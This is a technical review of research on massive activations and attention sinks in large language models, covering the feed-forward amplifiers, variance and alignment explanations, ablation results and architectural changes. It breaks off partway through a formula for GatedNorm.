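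This agrees with *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), by Yu and colleagues. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, that earlier paper found that highly aligned "super" weights can induce massive activations. They also cite *House of Cards* (2024), by Oh, Shin and Oh, which linked massive activations to a set of "massive weights" and found that disturbing them makes the model's performance collapse.

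Li and colleagues looked for unusual hidden units by measuring the lengths of the gate and up weight vectors for every hidden unit in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B (layer 1 in their zero-based numbering). A small group stood out, including unit 7890, the high-gain neuron that writes to dimension 2533. After the next layer normalises the first token's vector, the value in dimension 2533 is 1.26, while the average magnitude is 0.0048.

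Li and colleagues' interventions change attention, upstream of unit 7890, so they don't measure how much of the massive activation the unit supplies. The trace of a different model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, does allow such an estimate. Removing one hidden value left no output above 24.1, so that value must have supplied at least 304 of the original 328.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, divided the largest entry in a column by the column's average for each weight matrix of LLaMA2-7B. The extreme ratios were in the down projections of the second layer and the last two layers. The values entering the down projection were also extreme only in a few early and late layers. Massive activations remain in the residual stream throughout the middle layers, but those layers evidently don't produce them anew.

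They then checked whether the outliers in weights and activations occur in the same places, counting only values more than 1,000 times the average and using 100 sequences of 2,048 tokens for the activations. The match was complete in three comparisons:

- The hidden units with outlying down weights were the ones with outlying values.
- The residual-stream dimensions with outlying down weights were the ones with massive activations.
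- The tokens with outlying hidden values were the ones with massive activations.

A score of 100% is less impressive because LLaMA2-7B has massive activations in only two dimensions, so the score for dimensions could hardly have been 90%. But a chance match is still very unlikely among 4,096 dimensions, so the activation very probably passes through these weights.

According to An and colleagues, large gate and up weights cause extreme responses in the hidden units, SiLU and the multiplication amplify them, and large down weights carry the result into dimensions 1415 and 2533. But SiLU cannot amplify them, because its output is never larger in magnitude than its input, so the multiplication does the amplifying.

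### Removing the hidden value or the layer

When Raman and colleagues removed the hidden value at the product, the massive activation in LLaMA-3.2-3B disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts. The output follows mostly by arithmetic from the hidden value, but the experiment rules out the possibility that thousands of other hidden units jointly produced most of the 328.

The effect on the models' predictions is much harder to explain. Raman and colleagues set the massive values to zero either at the hidden units, before the down projection, or at the output, after it. The table gives the resulting perplexity on WikiText, averaged over 100 samples.

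| Model | Unchanged | Hidden values set to zero | Outputs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.57 | 6.24 | 1,138,151 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.94 | 7.15 | 21,601 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.36 | 4.37 | 1,309,212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52 | 6.64 | 71,836 |
| GPT-2 | 14.80 | 14.83 | 14.91 |

Both interventions should remove the massive activations, but the first does almost no harm, while the second destroys the performance of every model except GPT-2. Replacing the values with the mean of the surrounding array gave much the same pattern.

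The harmless result is surprising because Sun, Chen and colleagues had found that setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero raised its perplexity to infinity, and disturbing massive weights also causes a collapse. Raman and colleagues offer no explanation. One possibility is that zeroing the outputs clears only the few dimensions above the threshold and leaves the hidden unit's smaller contributions to other dimensions, so the first token reaches the next layer as a vector unlike any that occurred in training. Zeroing the hidden value removes the large and small contributions together. This would explain the difference between the two columns, but not why disturbing the massive weights is so damaging.

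The paper also gives two different baseline perplexities for LLaMA-3.2-3B on WikiText, 5.57 in one table and 7.83 in another. The researchers did not run a control in which they zeroed other hidden values of ordinary size. Until somebody repeats the experiment, its results are better evidence about where the activation comes from than about whether the model needs it.

Damage to performance is a poor guide to which component produces an outlier. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that masking the largest entries of the affected token's vector in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B lowered the model's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 80% to 49%. Masking randomly chosen entries of the same token lowered it to 56%. The model is sensitive to almost any crude change to this token, although the random masks may sometimes have included a massive dimension too.

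The same paper tried to separate the contributions of the feed-forward layer and the RMSNorm before it. It removed each in turn from layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and plotted the hidden states across all layers. Without the feed-forward layer, a massive activation still appeared in the intermediate layers and then faded. Without RMSNorm, the activation persisted through the network but was much smaller. The paper presents these results only as plots for one model, and it includes no control that removes the feed-forward layer from a different transformer layer.

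The first of these results is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, at least if layer 7 is supposed to be the only source. The paper concludes that the feed-forward layer both generates and sustains massive activations, but the one at layer 7 runs only once per forward pass, so it cannot keep sustaining an activation at layer 20. More likely, another layer contains a weaker amplifier that takes over when the main one is missing, and later layers then remove its smaller output. Qwen2.5-7B has two amplifying blocks even in ordinary operation. Removing the feed-forward layers one at a time, and then in pairs, would test this explanation.

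The RMSNorm result has a simpler problem, which is that removing RMSNorm removes both the rescaling of the vector and the learned gains. If the raw vector were half as long as the normalised one, a quadratic layer's output would fall to a quarter even if the gains had no effect. A better ablation would keep the rescaling and replace only the gains with a single common value.

It would also leave open what happens when a model is trained without normalisation from the start. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that models trained with an element-wise function in place of normalisation do not develop massive activations. They credit Owen and colleagues' *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) with the same observation.

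### Models that fit less well

An and colleagues found that activation outliers in OPT-6.7B are more dispersed than those in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, which form compact clusters. They connect this with OPT's feed-forward design, which has two matrices with a ReLU between them and no gate. An ungated layer may have to use many hidden units to produce outliers, so a more scattered pattern is not surprising. Looking for one high-gain neuron and a couple of dimensions, as in LLaMA2-7B, could therefore miss much of what happens in OPT.

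GPT-2 fits the account of where massive activations begin but not of why they matter. Its largest massive activation is about −450, a magnitude well above the usual threshold, but removing it hardly affects perplexity at either point. Evidently, a feed-forward layer can produce a massive activation that the model's predictions barely depend on.

The position of the jump in LLaMA-3.1-8B is uncertain. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* places it at layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. An and colleagues found outliers in almost the same locations before and after fine-tuning in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, so the one-layer difference may come from the method used to identify the jump. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that values in this model family behave differently after the jump from those in Qwen3, where they peak sharply.

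An and colleagues also saw more pronounced outliers among the hidden units in deeper layers of LLaMA-3 and Falcon-7B. These outliers could belong to the cancelling stage, or amplification in these models could be less confined to the early layers.

Outlier activations rise more smoothly in Gemma and Qwen3.5 than the simple account predicts, and none of these papers traces either model block by block. The detailed evidence comes mostly from Llama, Mistral and earlier Qwen models, nearly all of which use SwiGLU. A smooth rise could come from several moderate feed-forward amplifiers in succession, or attention could contribute a substantial part of it. A table of block outputs like the one for LLaMA2-7B would greatly help to decide between these explanations.

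### What an ablation leaves open

The main objection to all this evidence is that removing a path can show that the outlier passes through it, but not how the path formed or what activates it. In the formula $y_k\approx\lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$, removing the amplifying weights sets $\lambda$ to zero, but an earlier change that sets $\cos\theta$ to zero also eliminates the massive activation.

In the LLaMA-3.2-3B trace, the normalised vector had no entry above 4.2, yet its dot product with one row of weights was 36.5, so the first token's vector must already have matched that row's pattern when it reached the feed-forward layer. The first token also stands out beforehand in Qwen3-4B, where attention in layer 7 already concentrates on it to some extent before that layer's feed-forward part runs.

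The weights also need an explanation. An and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that outlying weights produce outlying activations, but they name softmax attention as the root cause. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head can leave a token nearly unchanged only by putting most of its attention on tokens that contribute little, which requires large gaps between the scores. Normalisation compresses the inputs from which the head computes those scores. Earlier feed-forward layers compensate by producing extreme activations, which lead to larger gradients, and these gradients enlarge the weights.

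On this account, the large weights are the final effect in the causal chain, even though they act first in the forward pass. An and colleagues support it with small GPT-2 models, in which certain changes to attention before training prevented the outliers from forming. We can't test the account by examining the weights of the trained LLaMA2-7B, because the large weights would look the same whether or not it is correct.

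## Why does the amplifier respond to the first token and to delimiters?

A feed-forward layer uses the same weights at every position, so the tokens it amplifies must already differ from the others when they reach it. Normalisation and residual connections also treat all positions alike, so the difference must come from the token's embedding or from earlier attention layers. For the first token, attention is the more likely source, because the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself.

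Two explanations build on this fact. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that attention turns the first token's vector towards the trigger direction (the alignment account). Li and colleagues propose that later tokens lose variance by averaging over their context, which leaves the first token as an outlier (the variance account).

### The first token's fixed route

Number the tokens from 0, and let $x_j$ be the normalised vector of token $j$ as it enters an attention layer. If head $h$ gives token $t$ the attention weights $A^{(h)}_{tj}$, the layer's output is

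$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_t=\sum_h W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\sum_{j\le t}A^{(h)}_{tj}\,x_j ,$$

where $W_V^{(h)}$ makes the value vectors and $W_O^{(h)}$ projects the result back into the residual stream. For the first token, the inner sum has only one term. Softmax over a single score always returns 1, so

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_0=\Big(\sum_h W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\Big)x_0=W_{VO}\,x_0 .$$

The queries and keys no longer affect the result, and neither does the position encoding, because LLaMA models apply it only to queries and keys. Only one matrix remains, and it is the same for every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, it consistently steers the first token towards the trigger direction.

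Their main evidence is a probe of whole vocabularies. They placed each vocabulary item at position 0 and counted how many developed massive activations.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Items without massive activations | Share with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 113 | 99.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 32,000 | 111 | 99.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 128,256 | 300 | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 2,477 | 98.4% |
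| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 2,419 | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 106 | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 112 | 99.9% |

The same vocabulary items rarely develop massive activations at later positions, so position matters far more than token identity. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector depends only on which token it is. One run per vocabulary item therefore covers every text that could follow.

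The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings are still close to their initial values, probably because training seldom updated them. Because $W_{VO}$ is linear, it can map 31,887 embeddings towards the same direction only if they have something in common. Trained embeddings may share a component that the matrix maps towards the trigger direction, and the rarely updated embeddings would lack this component.

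Two attention layers and one feed-forward layer come before the amplifier in LLaMA2-7B, and seven attention layers and six feed-forward layers come before it in Qwen3-8B. The path from the token to the amplifier is therefore nonlinear, but it is still a fixed function of a single token. It also doesn't have to make the affected tokens' vectors similar to each other. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the trigger direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other. The explanation is therefore consistent with the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B still pointing in different directions just before the amplifying layer.

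### What averaging does to later tokens

The variance account starts from the other tokens. Suppose each value vector is $v_j=\mu+\delta_j$, where the mean $\mu$ is the same for all of them and the deviations $\delta_j$ are independent, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. A token that attends to its context with weights $p_j$ receives

$$o=\sum_j p_j v_j=\mu+\sum_j p_j\delta_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(o)=\sigma^2\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

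When attention puts equal weights on $n$ tokens, the variance of its output is $\sigma^2/n$. The first token therefore keeps all of the variance, while the tenth keeps a tenth and the hundredth keeps a hundredth. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) made essentially this argument for randomly initialised transformers, whose attention weights are almost equal. This means the first token differs from the rest even before training.

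Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the trained LLaMA2-7B. In layer 2, right after the attention heads averaged the value vectors, they measured how much each dimension varied across many sequences. They used sequences of random tokens because a fixed start token produces the same vector every time and so has no variance. The variance was by far the highest at position 0 and dropped sharply over the next positions.

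They then tried to turn an ordinary token into an attention sink. They blocked attention from position 10 to all earlier tokens and left the tokens after it unchanged. Position 10 became a new sink, as did a masked token in LLaMA-3-8B. This is strong evidence that isolation is enough to make a sink. But both accounts predict this result, since an isolated token keeps its full variance and also passes through $W_{VO}$ unmixed.

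Their other intervention left the mask alone. It amplified the difference between position 10's attention output and the mean value vector,

$$o'=\mu+\lambda\,(o-\mu),$$

and position 10 attracted more attention as $\lambda$ grew. As a control, they multiplied the whole output by $\lambda$, and no sink formed. They concluded that the critical factor is variance, and that simply making a vector longer is not enough.

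The attention layer's output projection tends to put larger weights on the dimensions where the first token varies most, with a mean rank correlation of 0.32, so the difference survives into the residual stream. The first token's vector then triggers unit 7890, the high-gain neuron. The neuron responds because the vector is aligned with its gate row, and high variance alone doesn't explain that alignment.

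### Variance or direction?

The control experiment does not support variance as clearly as Li and colleagues think. Subtracting the amplified output from the control output gives

$$\lambda o-\big[\mu+\lambda(o-\mu)\big]=(\lambda-1)\,\mu ,$$

which is a constant vector, the same for every input. Adding a constant doesn't change a variance. For a given output $o$, both versions therefore multiply the variance by exactly $\lambda^2$, and yet only one of them creates a sink. What differs is the direction. Averaging has left position 10 fairly close to the mean, so the control mostly produces a longer copy of $\mu$, while the amplified version consists mostly of the deviation from $\mu$.

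Start tokens cause a similar problem. A start token at position 0 has the same vector in every text, so its variance across texts is zero, but it still develops massive activations. Li and colleagues could reply that variance is shorthand for a single vector's distance from the average, but distance alone would not explain the activations. If the first tokens' vectors were just widely scattered, some would land near the trigger direction and others far from it, or on the opposite side, where SiLU closes the gate. In the vocabulary probe, at least 98% landed close enough to the trigger direction to activate the amplifier.

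Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, also treat elevated variance as the common condition behind the interventions, but some of their measurements count against this. In LLaMA-3.2-1B without a start token, the length of the first attention layer's output averaged 1.04 at position 0, 1.03 at position 1 and 0.87 at position 64. The decline from position 0 to position 64 fits the variance account. However, the amplifier has to respond differently to the first and second tokens, and a 1% gap is a very weak signal for that, even after squaring.

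By the time the vectors reach the amplifying feed-forward layer of the same model, the gap is large. In one random sequence, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* reports a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 at the first token, and values between −0.8 and 1.0 at the next four tokens. No other dimension of the first token's vector reached 2.

The same paper reports the experiment that best separates the effect of direction from that of variance. The researchers generated random input vectors for the feed-forward layer from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that each contained a few large values. The layer produced massive activations when they moved the largest value into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742. Moving the value only reorders the numbers in a vector, so the vector's length and variance stay the same and only its direction changes.

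In LLaMA2-7B, the equivalent dimension is 310, which acts mainly through two hidden units, including unit 7890. The value in the dimension must be large and positive in LLaMA models, but large and negative in Qwen models.

The paper claims that this one dimension controls the massive activations, which is probably too strong. In ten ordinary sentences, the researchers overwrote the first token's value in dimension 894 and measured attention in the next layer. The first token received 89% of the attention at the normal value of about 8.8, and still about 89% when the value was set to zero. Its share dropped to 46% only at −7.5 and below. A first token with an ordinary value in dimension 894 therefore remains a sink, so the rest of its vector must also match the trigger to some extent.

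The paper also shows that an assumption behind the quadratic form holds better in some models than in others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treated SiLU as the identity for tokens with massive activations. That is roughly right for LLaMA2-7B, where the vector of gate values keeps 81% of its length after SiLU and has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures are 16% and 0.23. The response is still approximately quadratic in the dominant dimension when its value is large, because the few hidden units that contribute most to the result have open gates.

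The alignment account has a gap of its own. If the first token gets its push from a component that nearly all embeddings share, later tokens should get the same push, because averaging preserves whatever the averaged vectors have in common. Peng and colleagues use a simple model in which every value vector has length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with a common axis. The expected squared length of the attention output is then

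$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

Peng and colleagues argue that the first token keeps a steadier direction because nothing mixes into it. But in their model the later tokens would be steadier, because the part along the common axis, $\alpha^2$, is the same at every position and averaging shrinks only the rest.

Real heads, however, normally attend to some kinds of tokens and ignore others. At position 0, a head can attend only to the first token, so it copies a value that it would rarely copy elsewhere. This could explain why the first token's output is distinctive, and researchers could test this explanation one head at a time.

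Attention makes the first token recognisable. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a linear boundary separates the first token's vectors from those of later tokens after the first attention layer, and that a sparse set of neurons then enlarges the first token's vector. Peng and colleagues found that in LLaMA-3.1-8B the first token's vector already differs from those of other tokens before the second feed-forward layer. After that layer, it points in nearly the same direction for every input.

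The two accounts therefore describe the same cause, which is that no other token mixes into the first token's attention output. The variance measured across many texts is an effect of this. A feed-forward layer processes one normalised vector at a time, so it can respond only to that vector's direction. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a related dispute about transformers without position encodings, reporting that variance could not fully explain how the models stored position. In the LLaMA models, at least, attention determines which token is amplified, and the feed-forward layer amplifies it. The size of the attention output still matters somewhat, because the residual stream adds it to the token's own vector, and a larger output changes the direction of the sum more.

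### Delimiters and repeated words

Unlike the first token, a full stop in the middle of a text can attend to earlier tokens under the causal mask. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that it still attends mostly to itself in many heads, because the embeddings of delimiters are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's vector of learned gains, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long in the early layers. Its attention output is then close to $W_{VO}x$, as for a first token, and the delimiter's vector ends up near the same trigger direction.

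A long vector favours a token's attention to itself because the token's score with itself multiplies a query and a key that both come from that vector. Doubling the vector's length therefore quadruples this score but only doubles the token's scores with other tokens. As long as the score with itself is positive, the token's own share of the attention grows.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this chain but report no measurements of it, so it has less support than the account of the first token. It also seems to predict massive activations where none occur. For the sentence pair "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Su, Sun and colleagues found massive activations at "Summer" and at the first full stop, but not at the second. Both full stops have the same embedding, so both should have the same long vector. Perhaps the second one attends less to itself because its attention is spread over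 more earlier tokens, but the explanation is still incomplete.

Repeated words are easier to explain. If a text consists of one word repeated, all the value vectors in the first layer are identical, and any weighted average of them is that same vector. The fiftieth copy therefore gets the same attention output as the first. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* found that repeated tokens develop unusually large vectors and attract about as much attention as a first token normally does. Li and colleagues attribute this to variance, which averaging identical vectors does not reduce, but the alignment account predicts the same result.

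*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes the reverse experiment in Pythia-1B, which put a different token among the repeats. That token and the one after it received visibly less attention than the repeats, as expected if mixing stops a token from becoming a sink. The result only partly fits this explanation, because the first token of these sequences was hardly a sink in this model.

### When the embedding does the selecting

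The start token's embedding, rather than attention, can mark the token. Peng and colleagues removed the start token from the input of several models and counted the heads in which position 0 received more than 30% of the attention. In Mistral-7B, the share of such heads fell from 87% to 2%, so its sink depends almost entirely on the start token's embedding. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the share fell only from 90% to 79%, and from the third layer onwards it hardly changed (91.5% and 90.9%), so this model marks whatever token comes first within a couple of layers.

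Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how many earlier tokens each token can attend to. The first token often falls outside that window during training, so learning to mark its position helps the model less. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only one sliding-window model, which also differs from the LLaMA models in other ways.

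The start token's embedding has a strong effect in LLaMA models too. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* moved the start token to position 16, where it could attend to 15 earlier tokens, and it still developed massive activations in early layers of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The token may isolate itself much as delimiters are supposed to, or its embedding may already be close enough to the trigger direction. Either way, it seems that both a token's position and a special embedding can produce massive activations in LLaMA models.

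GPT-2 marks the first token in yet another way, by adding a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before any attention layer runs. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in models that do this to three components: the first feed-forward layer's transformation of the position vector, a learned bias in the queries, and the structure of the key projection. They also found that architectures lacking any one of these still develop sinks. Their work means that a feed-forward layer can recognise the first token without help from the causal mask, but it does not show how GPT-2's massive activations form.

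### Training models without the variance gap

Li and colleagues also trained models with modified attention to test whether closing the variance gap would prevent outliers. The models were LLaMA-style, with 152 million parameters and 12 layers, and were trained on 20 billion tokens. One variant used sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately. The weights don't have to sum to one, so later tokens add up value vectors instead of averaging them. The other kept softmax but added head-wise RMSNorm, which divides each head's output by its root-mean-square and applies learned gains before the output projection. This makes the outputs about the same size at every position.

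Both variants greatly reduced attention sinks. They also kept the first token's largest entry much closer to its average entry than in the baseline, where the ratio rose steeply in the early layers. The sigmoid model learned more slowly than the baseline and had a worse validation loss. Head-wise RMSNorm sped up training, and its advantage held across four random seeds:

| Average over four runs | Softmax baseline | Head-wise RMSNorm |
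|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 2.748 | 2.707 |
| Validation loss | 2.781 | 2.742 |
| Largest entry divided by mean entry | 82.7 | 33.7 |

The difference in validation loss corresponds to a perplexity about 4% lower and is several times the variation between seeds. The outliers shrank but did not disappear. The ratio in the last row fell by more than half, but it is still above the value of about 4 expected for 768 normally distributed numbers, where 768 is the width of these models.

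This result supports the variance account more than the other results do. Head-wise RMSNorm equalises the size of each head's output and, apart from the learned gains, keeps its direction the same, so it should have made little difference if size were irrelevant. But as well as removing the variance gap between positions, it stops heads that focus on a few tokens from outweighing heads that average over many. The sigmoid result is even harder to interpret, because when attention weights don't have to sum to one, a head no longer has to put surplus attention somewhere.

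Li and colleagues note that they have not tested either change on models with billions of parameters. All their variants kept the SwiGLU feed-forward layers, which could still have learned to amplify as strongly as in the baseline. Evidently, a network does not always amplify as strongly as it can.

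## Do outliers still form when the feed-forward layer is changed or removed before training?

Transformers trained without feed-forward layers still develop outliers, but only about a sixth as large as usual. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. The result counts against the strong claim, which implies that such models should have no comparable outliers. Several other changes that left the feed-forward layers intact shrank the outliers even more.

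### The baseline model

The baseline follows the design of LLaMA2-7B, with 32 attention heads of 128 dimensions each. The researchers trained it on web text, then measured its perplexity, largest activation and sink ratio on a separate collection. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The baseline had a perplexity of 10.1, a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio of 46%.

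The March 2026 preprint gives the length of training as 100 billion tokens in its main text, but as 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, or 10 billion in total, in its list of settings. The number of steps may be missing a zero, since the list also includes 2,000 warm-up steps, which would be an unusually large share of a 5,000-step run. The later ICML version may resolve the discrepancy. If 10 billion is correct, the models were trained on only about 1.4 tokens per parameter, and their outliers may have been far from their final size.

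### Four feed-forward designs

The researchers replaced SwiGLU with the older two-matrix GELU layer, then with a single linear layer. In a fourth model, they replaced all the feed-forward layers with extra attention layers.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| GELU | 10.1 | 3,369 | 69.3% |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 688 | 58.9% |
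| Attention only | 10.8 | 637 | 73.9% |

The GELU model shows that a network can produce massive activations without multiplying two projections. The gap between the largest activations, 3,818 and 3,369, is too small to mean much. Training the baseline on twice as many tokens cut its largest activation to 1,848, and the paper mentions no repeated runs with other random seeds.

The drop below 700 is harder to dismiss, because weaker learning alone doesn't seem to explain it. The linear and attention-only models are worse language models than the baseline, but a SwiGLU model trained with too low a learning rate had a perplexity of 11.8, worse than the attention-only model, and its largest activation was still 1,447.

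Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward design strongly affects how efficiently a network amplifies massive activations, but is not their primary cause. In their account, SwiGLU and GELU layers produce most of the growth in a single step, while linear and attention layers have to build it up gradually. The preprint gives no layer-by-layer values for the linear and attention models, so readers can't check how gradual the growth was.

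Whether this refutes the strong claim depends on what counts as a comparable outlier. A value of 637 easily passes the threshold of 100, but the paper doesn't report the median needed for the other half of the 2024 criterion. A better way to compare outliers is by their effect on the next layer. Suppose one entry is 637 and the other 4,095 are 0.2, as in a typical LLaMA2-7B vector. The root-mean-square is then about 10, and RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.02. With an entry of 3,818, they would shrink to about 0.003. In both cases the outlier dominates the vector that the next layer receives, so the smaller outlier could serve much the same function.

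The strong claim therefore fails in its simple form. A narrower version could still be true, that outliers need a nonlinear feed-forward layer to reach magnitudes of several thousand, at least in models of this size. The weak claim fits all four results because it only requires that networks use a feed-forward amplifier when they have one.

### Growth without an amplifier

At the first token, attention reduces to multiplication by the fixed matrix $W_{VO}$. The linear and attention-only models therefore both process this token by repeatedly normalising the vector, multiplying it by a matrix and adding the result to the residual stream. This may be why their largest activations are so similar, assuming that these occur at the first token, as in ordinary models.

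Normalisation allows a linear network to build up an outlier by feedback. Suppose that each layer has a weight $w$ from dimension $k$ back to itself. Ignoring the other weights, each layer updates the residual stream by

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + w\,\frac{h_k}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} .$$

At first $h_k$ is an ordinary entry and the layer adds little to it. Each addition increases $h_k$'s share of the vector, so the next layer adds more. Once $h_k$ dominates the vector, the fraction approaches its limit of $\sqrt d = 64$, and growth settles at $64w$ per layer. With 64 layers, a weight of only 0.17 would be enough to produce an outlier of nearly 700.

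This is one possible route, but nobody has yet looked for it in the trained weights. It is slow because a linear update grows with the length of the normalised vector, which is 64, while a SwiGLU update grows with the square of that length, 4,096. It is also less selective, because ordinary tokens receive a similar update in proportion to their own value in dimension $k$. The first token therefore needs to start with a larger value in that dimension.

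*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder change to the feed-forward layer. Models with 2 billion parameters were trained on 120 billion tokens with a sigmoid in the gate instead of SiLU. A sigmoid returns a number between 0 and 1, so a hidden unit can never exceed its up projection in magnitude, and its output grows linearly with a large input instead of quadratically. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300, and the loss rose by 0.011, which is an increase of about 1% in perplexity.

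A GELU unit's output also grows only linearly, yet the GELU model above came within 12% of its SwiGLU baseline. The two experiments differ in model size, training data and learning rate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the activation function's shape alone doesn't determine how large the outliers become. Larger weights can compensate for a weaker function, and how far they do so may depend on how much this improves the network.

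### Smaller outliers with the same feed-forward layers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also changed the normalisation and attention of their baseline while keeping SwiGLU. Outliers were smaller after every change in this table than after removing the feed-forward layers.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
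| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 202 | 4.5% |
| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |
| Head dimension of 8 | 11.3 | 291 | 4.1% |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm to the output of every attention and feed-forward layer. Before learned gains are applied, no layer can add more than 64 to any dimension, so the model needs at least nine layers to reach 520. The researchers say this cap prevents extreme values from accumulating. However, 64 layers that each added 64 would reach 4,096, and learned gains could raise the limit further. The cap rules out a sudden jump to thousands, but the model, which had the best perplexity in the table, evidently also had little to gain from building up to such values gradually.

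The query-key variant, which normalises the input only for queries and keys, almost eliminated the outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as confirmation that networks produce outliers mainly to influence queries and keys. But the outliers might instead have disappeared because they became harmful, whatever their original purpose. The feed-forward layers in this variant receive their input without normalisation, so an entry of 3,000 would reach them at full size and could disrupt everything they compute.

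DynamicTanh replaces each normalisation with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, which acts on each entry separately, so one large entry can no longer shrink the others. Both teams found much smaller outliers with this function (the largest activation Qiu and colleagues got was 73), but their results differ on how much it raises perplexity. In the 7B model, perplexity hardly changed, whereas Qiu and colleagues got a loss 0.259 higher than their baseline, which is about 30% more perplexity.

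Differences in learning rate could explain much of this disagreement. The 2B model with DynamicTanh trained stably only at a learning rate of 0.0005, the lowest tested, while the baseline used 0.0043. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained all their normalisation variants at 0.0003. Outliers may therefore matter more at higher learning rates, although the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

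### Attention gates and head dimension

A gate on attention multiplies its output by learned factors, which can reduce a head's output when it isn't useful. The gates in the table depend on the token's current hidden state. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the gates fixed, or let them depend only on the token's position or its embedding, the largest activation stayed between 1,755 and 1,966. A single state-dependent gate shared by all heads lowered it to 316, but the sink ratio was still 31%. These results support their view that attention sinks serve as a makeshift gate and become unnecessary when the model has an explicit one.

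In Qiu and colleagues' 2B model, gated attention reduced the largest activation only from 6,000 to 2,800. They attribute the remaining extreme values mostly to dimensions that are large at nearly every token, which attention gates don't remove. The largest activation can come from either these outlier dimensions or massive activations, so the two experiments may agree better than they appear to.

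Larger attention heads also lead to larger outliers. With the number of heads fixed at 32, increasing the head dimension from 8 to 16, 32, 64 and 128 raised the largest activation from 291 to 315, 829, 2,112 and 3,818. The researchers argue that larger heads have more room to keep the first token's key apart from other keys, which makes it easier to form a sink. But smaller heads also reduce the model's total attention capacity when the number of heads is fixed. When the researchers kept total capacity constant by using 512 heads of 8 dimensions, the largest activation was 1,205 and the sink ratio was 11%. Since 1,205 is still well below 3,818, head dimension has an effect of its own, but lower capacity accounts for part of the drop to 291.

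All these models had SwiGLU layers that could have produced activations in the thousands. Having an amplifier was not enough for extreme outliers to form, as with Li and colleagues' changes to attention.

The amplifier may go unused because the gate makes outliers unnecessary, so the amplifying weights never grow. Alternatively, the weights may grow as usual, but the altered attention no longer turns the first token towards the trigger direction. The preprint doesn't report the feed-forward weights of the gated models. Measuring the norms of their matrices $U_k$ would distinguish the two explanations, because the unusually large norms should be missing only if the first is correct.

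### What the network gains from an outlier

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers are useful because they rescale the rest of a vector. If an outlier accounts for a fraction $r$ of the vector's length, RMSNorm leaves the other entries with a combined length of

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

With $r = 0.99$, the outlier shrinks the other entries to 14% of the size they would otherwise have. The network can therefore scale down all of a token's other entries by adjusting one dimension.

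One experiment capped activations in the residual stream throughout training to test whether training depends on large values. With a cap of 10 or 100, the ordinary model diverged. With a cap of 1,000 it trained, but its loss curve had frequent spikes and ended 0.006 higher. A model with gated attention trained even with a cap of 10, with a loss 0.003 higher. So the ordinary model apparently relies on values above 100 for stable training, and gating attention removes most of that reliance.

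They then gave the network a direct way to rescale. GatedNorm takes the output $y$ of RMSNorm and multiplies it by a gate computed from $y$ itself,

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{2}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{1}y)\big)\odot y ,$$

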